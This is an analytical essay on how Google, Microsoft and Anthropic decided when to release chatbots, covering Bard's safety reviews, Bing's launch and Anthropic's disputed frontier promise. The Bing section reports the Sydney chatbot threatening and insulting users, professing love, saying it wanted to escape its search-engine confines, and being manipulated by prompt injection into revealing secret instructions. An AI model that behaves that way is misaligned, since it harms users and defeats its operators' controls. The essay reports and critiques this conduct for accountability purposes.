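In March, according to Bloomberg's sources, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them. Safety and ethics staff said managers had told them not to get in the way of the new products. In January, Google had laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programmes, as part of about 12,000 job cuts.

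Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They then judged a limited experimental launch appropriate, with stronger guardrails, continued training and disclaimers. A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

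People who are unhappy at work are more likely to talk to reporters, so the 18 employees may not represent the rest. Some at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the two sides agree that reviewers raised serious risks and that senior leaders knew of them and went ahead. They disagree about whether Gennai overruled the reviewers herself and whether the limits on the launch adequately addressed the risks.

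Google limited the release in meaningful ways, keeping Bard separate from its main search page and controlling who could join. It said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. By 2023 users could also get dangerous advice from ChatGPT, so Bard added less risk than it would have in 2021. But none of this resolved the concern Dean had described in December. In the weeks before the launch, employees were still finding dangerous errors that Bard stated confidently, and Google had lowered its fairness threshold instead of waiting for Bard to meet the old one.

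Competition therefore explains the speed of the launch and much of the change in standards. But even without ChatGPT, Google might well have expanded its public demonstrations of the chatbot step by step. It had opened AI Test Kitchen to some users three months before ChatGPT appeared, and it had been testing AI answers in search internally since early 2022. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's review council discussed a third version of AI Test Kitchen for the conference in May 2023.

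### Why Google had waited

Concern about safety and accuracy is the best-documented explanation, because Google recorded it years before ChatGPT's release gave the company a reason to excuse its delay. When Google announced Meena, it cited safety and bias as its reason for withholding a demonstration, and the LaMDA paper measured the problem. At the rate found in the researchers' tests, if each of Assistant's 500 million monthly users had asked LaMDA for one fact, about 134 million would have received an answer that known sources did not support. Google also funded work on the problem while it waited, which it would have had less reason to do if safety were a pretext. But these concerns alone can't explain the reversal, because LaMDA's accuracy still did not satisfy Google's own reviewers in March 2023.

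Outsiders tend to attribute Google's delay to the threat that a chatbot posed to its advertising. Grant and Metz noted that digital ads had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the previous year. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing startup, told them that people who got a perfect answer would not click on any ads. An example with invented numbers shows how this threat could explain both the delay and the rush. Suppose Google earns 10 cents from a page of search results and 4 cents from a chatbot's answer. With no rival, Google loses 6 cents by replacing the page. If a rival's chatbot would otherwise take a fraction *q* of Google's searches, keeping the page earns an average of 10(1 − *q*) cents, which is less than 4 once *q* exceeds 60%. Google would then earn more by replacing the page, assuming that doing so kept all its users.

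There is less direct evidence for this motive. Current and former employees told the *Wall Street Journal* that executives feared what public demonstrations might do to the search advertising business, a fear that Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* also emphasises. Executives may have feared that chatbots would replace searches, or that an embarrassing chatbot would damage trust in Google. The first fear fits poorly with some of the refusals. Executives also refused to let a few outside researchers use Meena, although this would not have cost Google any noticeable advertising revenue. Concern about advertising explains Google's urgency in December 2022 better than its caution in 2020.

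There is even less support for running costs as a motive. Neuron Makers, an unsigned online history, argues that a written answer cost far more to produce than a page of links and also threatened the ads that ran with the links. It argues that this hurt Google much more than Microsoft, because Bing had no comparable business to lose. The higher cost is plausible, since Meena generated 20 candidate replies for every one it gave, and LaMDA could run several rounds of searches after drafting a reply. Neuron Makers also reports that Bard used a lightweight version of LaMDA, which would have been cheaper to run. But while cost is a reason to avoid serving hundreds of millions of people, Google could have afforded a small demonstration, as its parent company took in nearly $283 billion in 2022.

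Slow decision-making played some part. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google's engineers had trouble getting access to its best models before the code red, and often experimented with other companies' models before working out how to get a project through the bureaucracy. Nemade, who had wanted a release, saw some good in the pressure from OpenAI. But bureaucracy can't explain the main events, because executives had considered the requests and refused them. Once they wanted a chatbot on the market, Google announced one in 68 days.

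Fear for Google's reputation fits more of the evidence than any of these explanations. Dean told staff it was a reason for holding back, at a meeting before the code red became public. Google had already been embarrassed in 2015, when its Photos service labelled images of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. Fear of more embarrassment would explain why Google refused even small demonstrations, since one bad transcript can make headlines, and why it limited its first public chatbot to talking about dogs.

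Concern for Google's reputation also helps to explain the change in December. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. ChatGPT had just become very popular despite its errors, so releasing a flawed chatbot looked less embarrassing than having none. Reputation and accuracy are hard to separate in a company that sells trustworthy answers, and the executives probably cared about both. But ChatGPT's success reduced only the risk to Google's reputation, and following Bard's diving advice was as dangerous in March 2023 as before.

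## Microsoft's launch of the Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on GPT-4. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, was holding that model back, partly to make it safer, and did not release it under its own name until five weeks later.

### How Microsoft came to have GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI had worked together since 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars to get early access to the models, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Microsoft's search team saw the model, found it much more powerful than the one that would soon run ChatGPT, and began working out how to build it into Bing.

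After only its first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a quarrel. OpenAI spent six months on safety work, which included teaching GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and stay civil, as well as red teaming. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the problems they uncover.

One of those testers, Nathan Labenz, tried a version that OpenAI expected to refuse every category of unsafe request, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalls supporting the launch but telling OpenAI that it did not have the model "anywhere close to under control." The failure suggests how much work remained while Microsoft was preparing to use the model, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless, since red teamers are supposed to find such failures.

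The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before use, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that October. The companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The review was due before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared documents on the model's risks for the board, and Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. No law required any of this, so only the two companies could enforce it.

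### The tests in India

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the exchange at length.

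The chatbot also got facts wrong and would not accept correction. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* (2023) reports that when Gupta cited a tweet by Elon Musk about buying Twitter, the chatbot dismissed it as a hoax. A second user, who had access from mid-December to early January, described similar treatment on the same forum page. One reply to this user ended, "You are human, and I am bot." According to Semafor, the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

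Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble those many people saw in February. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) points out that Gupta had also provoked the chatbot by swearing at it and threatening to expose it. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved in ordinary conversations. But Microsoft had good reason to expect provocation, which had forced it to withdraw its earlier chatbot, Tay, within 24 hours of its launch.

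### Microsoft's changing account

The complaint drew wide attention only in February 2023, after the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. A Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models," and said lessons from the tests had helped shape the new Bing.

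Readers could easily take this to mean that the Indian users had used an older, weaker system. But in June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said publicly that Microsoft, in the view of some people at OpenAI, had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Microsoft denied this. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told *The New York Times* that the India tests had not involved GPT-4.

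Later accounts contradicted the denial. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, wrote in a 2025 book that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. *The New Yorker* reported the same in April 2026, adding that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

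That settles which company was right about the model, but it is less certain that Microsoft skipped the review. That claim comes from Hagey and *The New Yorker*, who may have relied on some of the same insiders. It is also unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an earlier model, since Sydney had existed for two years by then. Microsoft's first statement may have been literally true, because the feature did begin with earlier models, but the statement left out the most important model.

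Microsoft's statement to the UK summit has a similar gap. The company wrote that it had used the joint review for several models, including GPT-4. The board may well have reviewed GPT-4 before the February launch. But under the companies' own rule, the review should have come before the model's first use in a product, and the test on the public in India appears to have been such a use.

OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, did not know about the test either. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard of it from an employee after a board meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the meeting but did not mention the test, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises the *Journal*'s reporting. The same winter, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious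 enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023.

Someone apparently tried to avoid the safety board again with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. She was testifying in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI over its shift toward profit. Rivals and the public have little reason to rely on a review that executives can skip without the directors finding out.

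### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft of the dangers of rushing to integrate its technology into Bing without training it more, and had suggested moving more slowly. OpenAI's main worry was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready* quotes Ars Technica's summary of the report at length.

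The chatbot did both, which makes the warning look prescient. However, the *Journal*'s sources described the warning four months after the chatbot's behaviour had become famous, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a slower release, because it was running ChatGPT and the two companies' sales teams sometimes pursued the same customers.

OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before opening ChatGPT to the public, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing, and some employees feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. Others thought Microsoft could learn from watching how the public used ChatGPT. OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down, but its release of ChatGPT had just given Microsoft more to lose by waiting.

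Microsoft waited before launching the chatbot. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that the company first had to do a lot of work to build a "safety harness" around GPT-4. The safeguards at launch included filters on the chatbot's output, links to the websites behind its answers, and a preview limited to selected users. Microsoft and OpenAI had also tested the model and the finished product with red teams, some of whom used Bing as an ordinary person would.

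### The launch

Nadella and Altman presented the new Bing together. Microsoft (2023) called it an "AI copilot for the web" that could answer questions, hold a conversation and write text. In an interview with *The Verge* that week, Nadella called Google the 800-pound gorilla of search and said he hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance."

Nadella was speaking as a challenger. Gruber (2023) cites figures from the analytics company StatCounter that put Google's share of the world's searches at 93%. Bing's was about 3%. If an embarrassing chatbot would drive away a tenth of a search engine's users, and an impressive one would win over a tenth of its rival's, Google would risk 9.3 percentage points of the market to gain 0.3, and Microsoft the reverse. The tenth is invented, but the imbalance holds for any fraction, and it helps explain why Microsoft took the risk even after Tay.

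### Sydney in long conversations

Within days, users who had long conversations with the chatbot got strange replies. The best known went to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine and that it loved Roose, and insisted that he was not happily married. It threatened other users or told them it was conscious. Some users also used prompt injection, typing text that overrides a system's instructions, to make the chatbot reveal information that Microsoft had meant to keep secret.

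Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. The post said this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Both explanations fit the way language models work, since the model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far. Microsoft had placed hidden instructions at the start to keep the chatbot polite and useful, but every exchange added text that could lead it to behave differently. If, for illustration, the instructions were 500 words long and each exchange added 200, the instructions would make up a third of the text after 5 exchanges and a seventh after 15. These shares don't measure influence exactly, because a model can give some passages more weight than others. The text also included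 the chatbot's own replies, so once it had written something hostile or lovesick, it was more likely to continue that way.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. The user then had to start a new conversation, with the earlier text cleared. Microsoft soon began to relax the limits, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* and *Everything new for Bing*.

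| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| March | 10 | 120 |

To reassure people that they would hardly notice the limit, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 1% of a million conversations would be 10,000, and these long conversations were the most likely to go wrong.

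The limit made the behaviour much harder to trigger but did not change the model's underlying tendency. Bing also began to decline questions about Sydney or its feelings. These measures were sensible, and Microsoft could have taken them before the launch with little inconvenience to users, since by its own account most people needed no more than five turns.

### Whether only public use could reveal the fault

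Microsoft defended itself by saying it could not have found such problems on its own. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab." Yusuf Mehdi, who ran its consumer marketing, told Axios that nobody could build the perfect product in a lab. Nadella argued months later that a company can't fully align a model (make it behave as intended) in a simulation and that "you have to align it in the world."

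This argument has some merit. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of every 10,000. A team that tries 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure, while a million public conversations will produce about 100 examples. The public also does things that testers don't think of. Microsoft had not expected people to use a search engine for company, but some talked to it for two hours.

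But Sydney's fault was not that rare. It tended to appear in long conversations, especially when the user was rude, and an employee could have tested both conditions in an afternoon. ChatGPT, which used the same family of models, had stayed comparatively tame since November. This suggests that Sydney's fault came from a lack of further training, which OpenAI had reportedly warned about.

The complaint from India weakens the defence more. It supports Scott in that an ordinary user outside the lab found the behaviour, but Gupta reported it on Microsoft's own website 76 days before the launch. A small public test had therefore already exposed the problem, and Microsoft missed the report. Releasing the chatbot to more people did not address that failure, which required someone to read the forum and try to reproduce the problem.

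Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, found the exchange so damning that he first suspected a hoax. The evidence fits neglect better than Marcus's implication that Microsoft knew how badly the chatbot could behave and carried on regardless. If Parakhin had known of the public complaint, which any reader could find, it would have been reckless of him to boast that nobody had complained. Neglect is still a weak excuse, because Microsoft was running the test in order to learn from it.

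Even a successful test puts its participants at risk. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies should keep generative AI products in the lab until they are fully tested and safe. That standard would probably keep every chatbot off the market for good, because no lab can rule out every failure. A stricter version of Microsoft's test seems more practical. It would begin with short conversations and a small group who know they are testing an unfinished system, and the company would have to investigate serious complaints before admitting more people. According to Madhyamam, the users in India did not know they were using GPT-4.

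### What Microsoft gained

Nadella himself gave competition with Google as the reason for the launch, and the excitement over ChatGPT probably made Microsoft less willing to wait. But neither explains the whole project, since Sydney was running in India before ChatGPT existed and the search team had wanted GPT-4 as soon as it saw what the model could do. Marcus also blamed Microsoft for forcing Google to abandon its caution, but Google had declared its code red seven weeks before the Bing launch.

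The launch brought Bing attention and some new users. In March its search engine passed 100 million daily active users, a figure that includes people who never opened the chatbot. But Bing took very little of the market from Google. StatCounter put its share of the world's searches at about 3.4% at the end of 2023, up less than one percentage point from before the launch. The *Journal* cited estimates from the analytics firm YipitData that ChatGPT had nearly twice as many daily search sessions as Bing. By the end of the year Nadella was describing his challenge to Google as "exuberance," according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

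Microsoft could not have known this in February, and it might have gained even less by launching after Bard. But because so little market share was at stake in the end, Microsoft would probably have lost almost nothing by spending a few more weeks on training and setting a five-turn limit from the first day.

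## Did Anthropic abandon a promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it private until March 2023. A year later it was selling a model advertised as better than GPT-4. This surprised some people who had dealt with the company, because they thought it had promised not to push the frontier. Anthropic had published no such promise. The dispute is about what its leaders said in private and how far ahead of its rivals a model must be to count as pushing the frontier.

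### The Claude that stayed private

In its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. It said it had since begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller."

In the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic, then a company of about 50 employees, decided to keep testing Claude internally instead of releasing it, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a collective action problem.

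He explained himself again in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), Anthropic had worried that releasing its chatbot would start an arms race and leave too little time to build AI systems safely. After another company released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and that it could release its own. NDTV reported this as a revelation, though Anthropic had disclosed the main facts three years earlier.

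The 2023 essay emphasized research more and did not give an arms race as the reason for the delay. But just before describing the delay, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, so the two explanations are compatible.

By Amodei's account, then, the launch of a rival's product, ChatGPT, ended this restraint. It removed one reason for waiting, since Anthropic couldn't prevent a race that had already started. The other reason remained, because Anthropic had no more time than before to make its systems safe, and probably less. Anthropic still took about three months after ChatGPT's launch to release Claude.

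Perrigo writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told Kamath that the company had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI." Nobody can check either estimate, since a 50-person startup might not have matched ChatGPT's success. But Anthropic gave up a real chance at that success, whereas OpenAI had nothing to sell when it withheld GPT-2. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right to wait, though it was "not totally clear-cut."

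He also believes that the delay gained the world a few months, but that is harder to establish. Word of Claude may have got out anyway. In an online discussion of Anthropic's essay in March 2023, one reader guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another replied that even if this were true, OpenAI had still been the one to release a chatbot to the public and set off the excitement.

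### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

Critics most often cite a sentence from *Core views* in which Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." In context, the sentence explains a policy on publishing research. It expresses a wish, which other considerations could outweigh, and does not rule out having the best model.

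The essay's explanation of Claude's release doesn't rule that out either. If the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had only narrowed, Claude may still have been ahead, and at least one reader read the essay that way at the time. A company with a firm rule against leading would be unlikely to have written this.

Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic used stronger language, saying it must make "every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. But it then warned against being so cautious that the most careful researchers end up working on systems far behind the frontier.

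Amodei's public remarks were similar. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art." In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but had done a lot to stay on the frontier once it happened. Listeners could reasonably infer that Anthropic did not intend to lead, though he never said it wouldn't lead.

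The claim that Anthropic made an actual promise rests on private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." Critics quote his words in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a 2024 post that defends Claude 3. Moskovitz knew Amodei and had money in the company, so his account deserves to be taken seriously. But it is a summary of a conversation of uncertain date, and "meaningfully" is open to wide interpretation.

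Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a more specific policy. In late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Gwern discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length. Gwern understood that Anthropic would spend heavily to train models at or beyond the frontier and do safety research on them, but would release only second-best models to the public. It would wait for a rival to move before catching up. Anthropic was treating Claude this way at the time, which makes the account more believable, although Gwern published it only after Claude 3 came out.

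Even on Gwern's account, Anthropic was offering to hold back only its releases, so it could train the best model in the world as long as it did not sell it first.

Other reports are less direct. In the March 2023 discussion of Anthropic's essay, a reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay "near the front of the pack" but "not at the actual front," to avoid speeding up the race. The employee is anonymous, but the reader wrote this a year before Claude 3, so the dispute could not have influenced the memory. Other people recalled similar remarks only after Claude 3 came out. One critic has also reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

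A fundraising deck that leaked in 2023 seems to point the other way. In it, Anthropic told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of training. Critics took this as a plan to win the race. They doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars if Anthropic had also told them it would never sell the best product.

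Gwern saw no contradiction, because the deck is about training the best models, and a lab can train models without releasing them. Gwern added that two leading labs could discourage others from trying to catch up by holding improvements in reserve and releasing them whenever a newcomer became a threat. On whether investors would accept this, Gwern noted that OpenAI had raised billions while advising its own to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." This reading is possible but somewhat strained. The deck is good evidence that Anthropic meant to be among the leading labs, but it doesn't show much about what the company meant to release.

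### The dispute over Claude 3

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced three Claude 3 models. It said the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence." Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, noted that in the year since GPT-4's release no other model had beaten it so consistently, but that the scores were Anthropic's own.

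The comparison favoured Opus because, on every test but one, Anthropic had set it against the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, using prompts they had optimised for the tests. One reader compiled the published results and found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test for which both had scores.

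Opus stood out most on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search. It got about 50% right, while people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% to 75%. In an independent test on 267 puzzles from the *New York Times* word game Connections, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus scored 27.3. The next best model scored 17.7.

People who used Opus tended to rate it a little higher than its scores suggested. One researcher had written that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, then worked with it for a day and decided that it did "at least a little," especially in coding and mathematics. Opus was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo for some purposes and behind for others, and it was more expensive. Willison lists its price as $15 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $75 per million written. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. Reading and writing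 a million tokens each would therefore cost $90 with Opus and $40 with GPT-4 Turbo.

Critics argued that if Opus was better than its rivals, Anthropic had done what it had led people to believe it wouldn't do, and if it wasn't, the advertising was misleading.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered some of them in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*. He said he had talked regularly to senior staff before he joined and had never heard any of them promise to stay behind. They had told him they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, which he had always taken as a description of strategy. He attributed the belief in a promise to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone." Staff also pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's firm commitment, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models but does not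 forbid Anthropic to lead.

A game of telephone could explain why so many people had heard of a promise at second or third hand, but not the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who had each talked to Amodei directly. Hubinger also joined Anthropic only in 2023. A critic replied that another employee had described the idea as widespread at the company in 2022, though Hubinger disputed that this was what the employee had said.

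Some participants thought critics took the advertising too seriously, since marketing staff often write things that a company's leaders and engineers wouldn't endorse. A critic answered that nobody can hold a company to its word if its public statements don't count as evidence. The critic seems right about a claim this central, especially since Anthropic kept running advertisements that called Claude 3 the smartest model on the market.

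The post defends the release on different grounds. It argues that if OpenAI alone has the best model, OpenAI can charge high prices and attract most of the investment, but if several labs are comparable, investors can't tell who will win and expect smaller profits. In the post's example, OpenAI and Anthropic each receive a third of what OpenAI would have received alone, so total investment falls by a third. But the post assumes this drop, and its conclusion depends on it. A second strong lab might equally persuade investors that the market is larger than they had thought, or push the first lab to spend more. One commenter asked whether the argument implied that competition leads to worse products.

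Others said it was naive to expect a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment to hold itself back for long. Even if they were right, that does not excuse Anthropic if it encouraged the expectation. People had invested in the company, and perhaps taken jobs there, partly because they thought it wouldn't race. Anthropic could have corrected them with a short public statement that it had never made the promise or that it had changed its plans. After the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, one person reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

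### Four possible promises

People in the dispute used the word "promise" for at least four different things, and Claude 3 is compatible with some of them.

| Possible promise | Best evidence that Anthropic made it | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never release a model that is better than rivals' best | Gwern's account of a conversation in October 2022 | Yes, by a small margin and for some uses |
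| Never "meaningfully advance" the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz's account of a conversation with Amodei | Arguably |
| Do not speed up the field | Anthropic's published wish in March 2023 | Possibly, by putting pressure on OpenAI |
| Weigh the effect on the race before each release | Anthropic's published aim to be thoughtful, and Hubinger's recollection | Outsiders can't tell |

A promise never to lead the field would be the easiest to check, and Claude 3 would have broken it. The best direct evidence that Anthropic made such a promise is Gwern's account, but Anthropic's conduct also fits. In 2022 it held back the first Claude until a rival had launched, and Claude 2, released in 2023, was still weaker than GPT-4. But a small lab that was behind after GPT-4 came out would probably have released a weaker model anyway, so only the 2022 delay really supports the claim that Anthropic made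 this promise.

Whether Claude 3 broke Moskovitz's version of the promise depends on what "meaningfully" means. If it means a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Opus fell far short. A breach is much easier to argue if the standard is what Anthropic said about its own model. A promise that allows small advances would do little to slow anyone down. Suppose two labs take turns, and each new model beats the other lab's best by 5% on some measure of ability. After ten releases, the frontier has risen by 63% without either lab taking a large step.

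Anthropic said in writing that it didn't wish to speed up the field, but Claude 3's effect is hard to measure. A lab can speed up its rivals without outperforming them, for example by taking customers with a cheaper model. One user who planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude imagined OpenAI emailing its staff to move faster before too many other users switched. This is plausible, but there is no evidence of such an email.

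The fourth promise is the one Anthropic's staff accept, at least as a description of how the company worked. It is also the weakest, because a lab can think carefully about every release and still release everything.

The accounts suggest that in 2022 Anthropic had a working policy of not being the first to release, and that Amodei described it to some people in terms that sounded like a commitment. The policy appears to have lapsed after ChatGPT, when holding back no longer seemed likely to prevent a race. That is a defensible reason to change a policy, but it is harder to defend telling nobody, because the people who had relied on the policy learned of the change from a product launch. Some critics suspect that Amodei was deliberately vague or lied, but other people's accounts of private conversations can't settle whether they are right.

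### The case for staying at the frontier

Before it released Claude 3, Anthropic had already explained in *Core views* why it builds frontier models. It argued that safety research has to be empirical and that much of it requires large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's technique for training a model with written principles), don't work on small models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing proof of the danger.

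This is a good argument for having access to a powerful model, but it does not show that a lab must sell one or have the best one. Anthropic did its first safety research on Claude while keeping it private. A model slightly behind the best would probably have most of the same problems, and Anthropic warned in its essay only against falling "far behind."

Sales help fund the research. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that a frontier model would cost about $1 billion in 2024. On that trend, the next generation would cost about $10 billion. When he spoke, Anthropic had raised a little over $7 billion in total. A lab that wants to keep studying frontier models must therefore persuade customers and investors to pay for them, which is difficult if it always lets a rival sell the better product.

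Anthropic's other argument, made in its Claude 3 announcement, is that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top," in which rivals copy a successful lab's safety practices. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies had followed within months of Anthropic's scaling policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. But Anthropic published its own in September 2023, when its best model was still weaker than GPT-4, so it evidently didn't need to lead for rivals to copy it.

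Some readers of *Core views* drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. One commenter cited Anthropic's own finding that models can hardly add three-digit numbers until they reach a certain size, and then a slightly larger model gets 80% right. The commenter argued that if nobody can predict when an ability will appear, a careful lab should stop scaling until it works out what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic would presumably reply that other labs won't stop, so it would be studying old models while they built new ones. That reply is strong if Anthropic has little effect on its rivals' speed, but much weaker if its products push them to go faster.

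In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the essay never discussed incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Three years later, Amodei conceded much of the premise about incentives. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure," and that it makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies.

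Anthropic no longer seems to be following other labs. One of its critics writes that its releases now routinely push the frontier. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic's stated goal was "to stay on the frontier" while working on safety, and that from the beginning it had tried to make few promises and keep them. He asked people to judge the company by its actions, citing the Claude model it withheld in 2022 as an example. Anthropic did give something up by withholding that model, but at the time it had about 50 employees and no chatbot on the market.

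## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Its staff pointed to the policy as the company's firm commitment when they defended the release of Claude 3. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, before any rival had forced it to. In November it paused the release of new models, although its own rules did not appear to require a pause.

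### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. Some limited what customers could do with the model, and others protected its weights from theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2, while more capable ones would need the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

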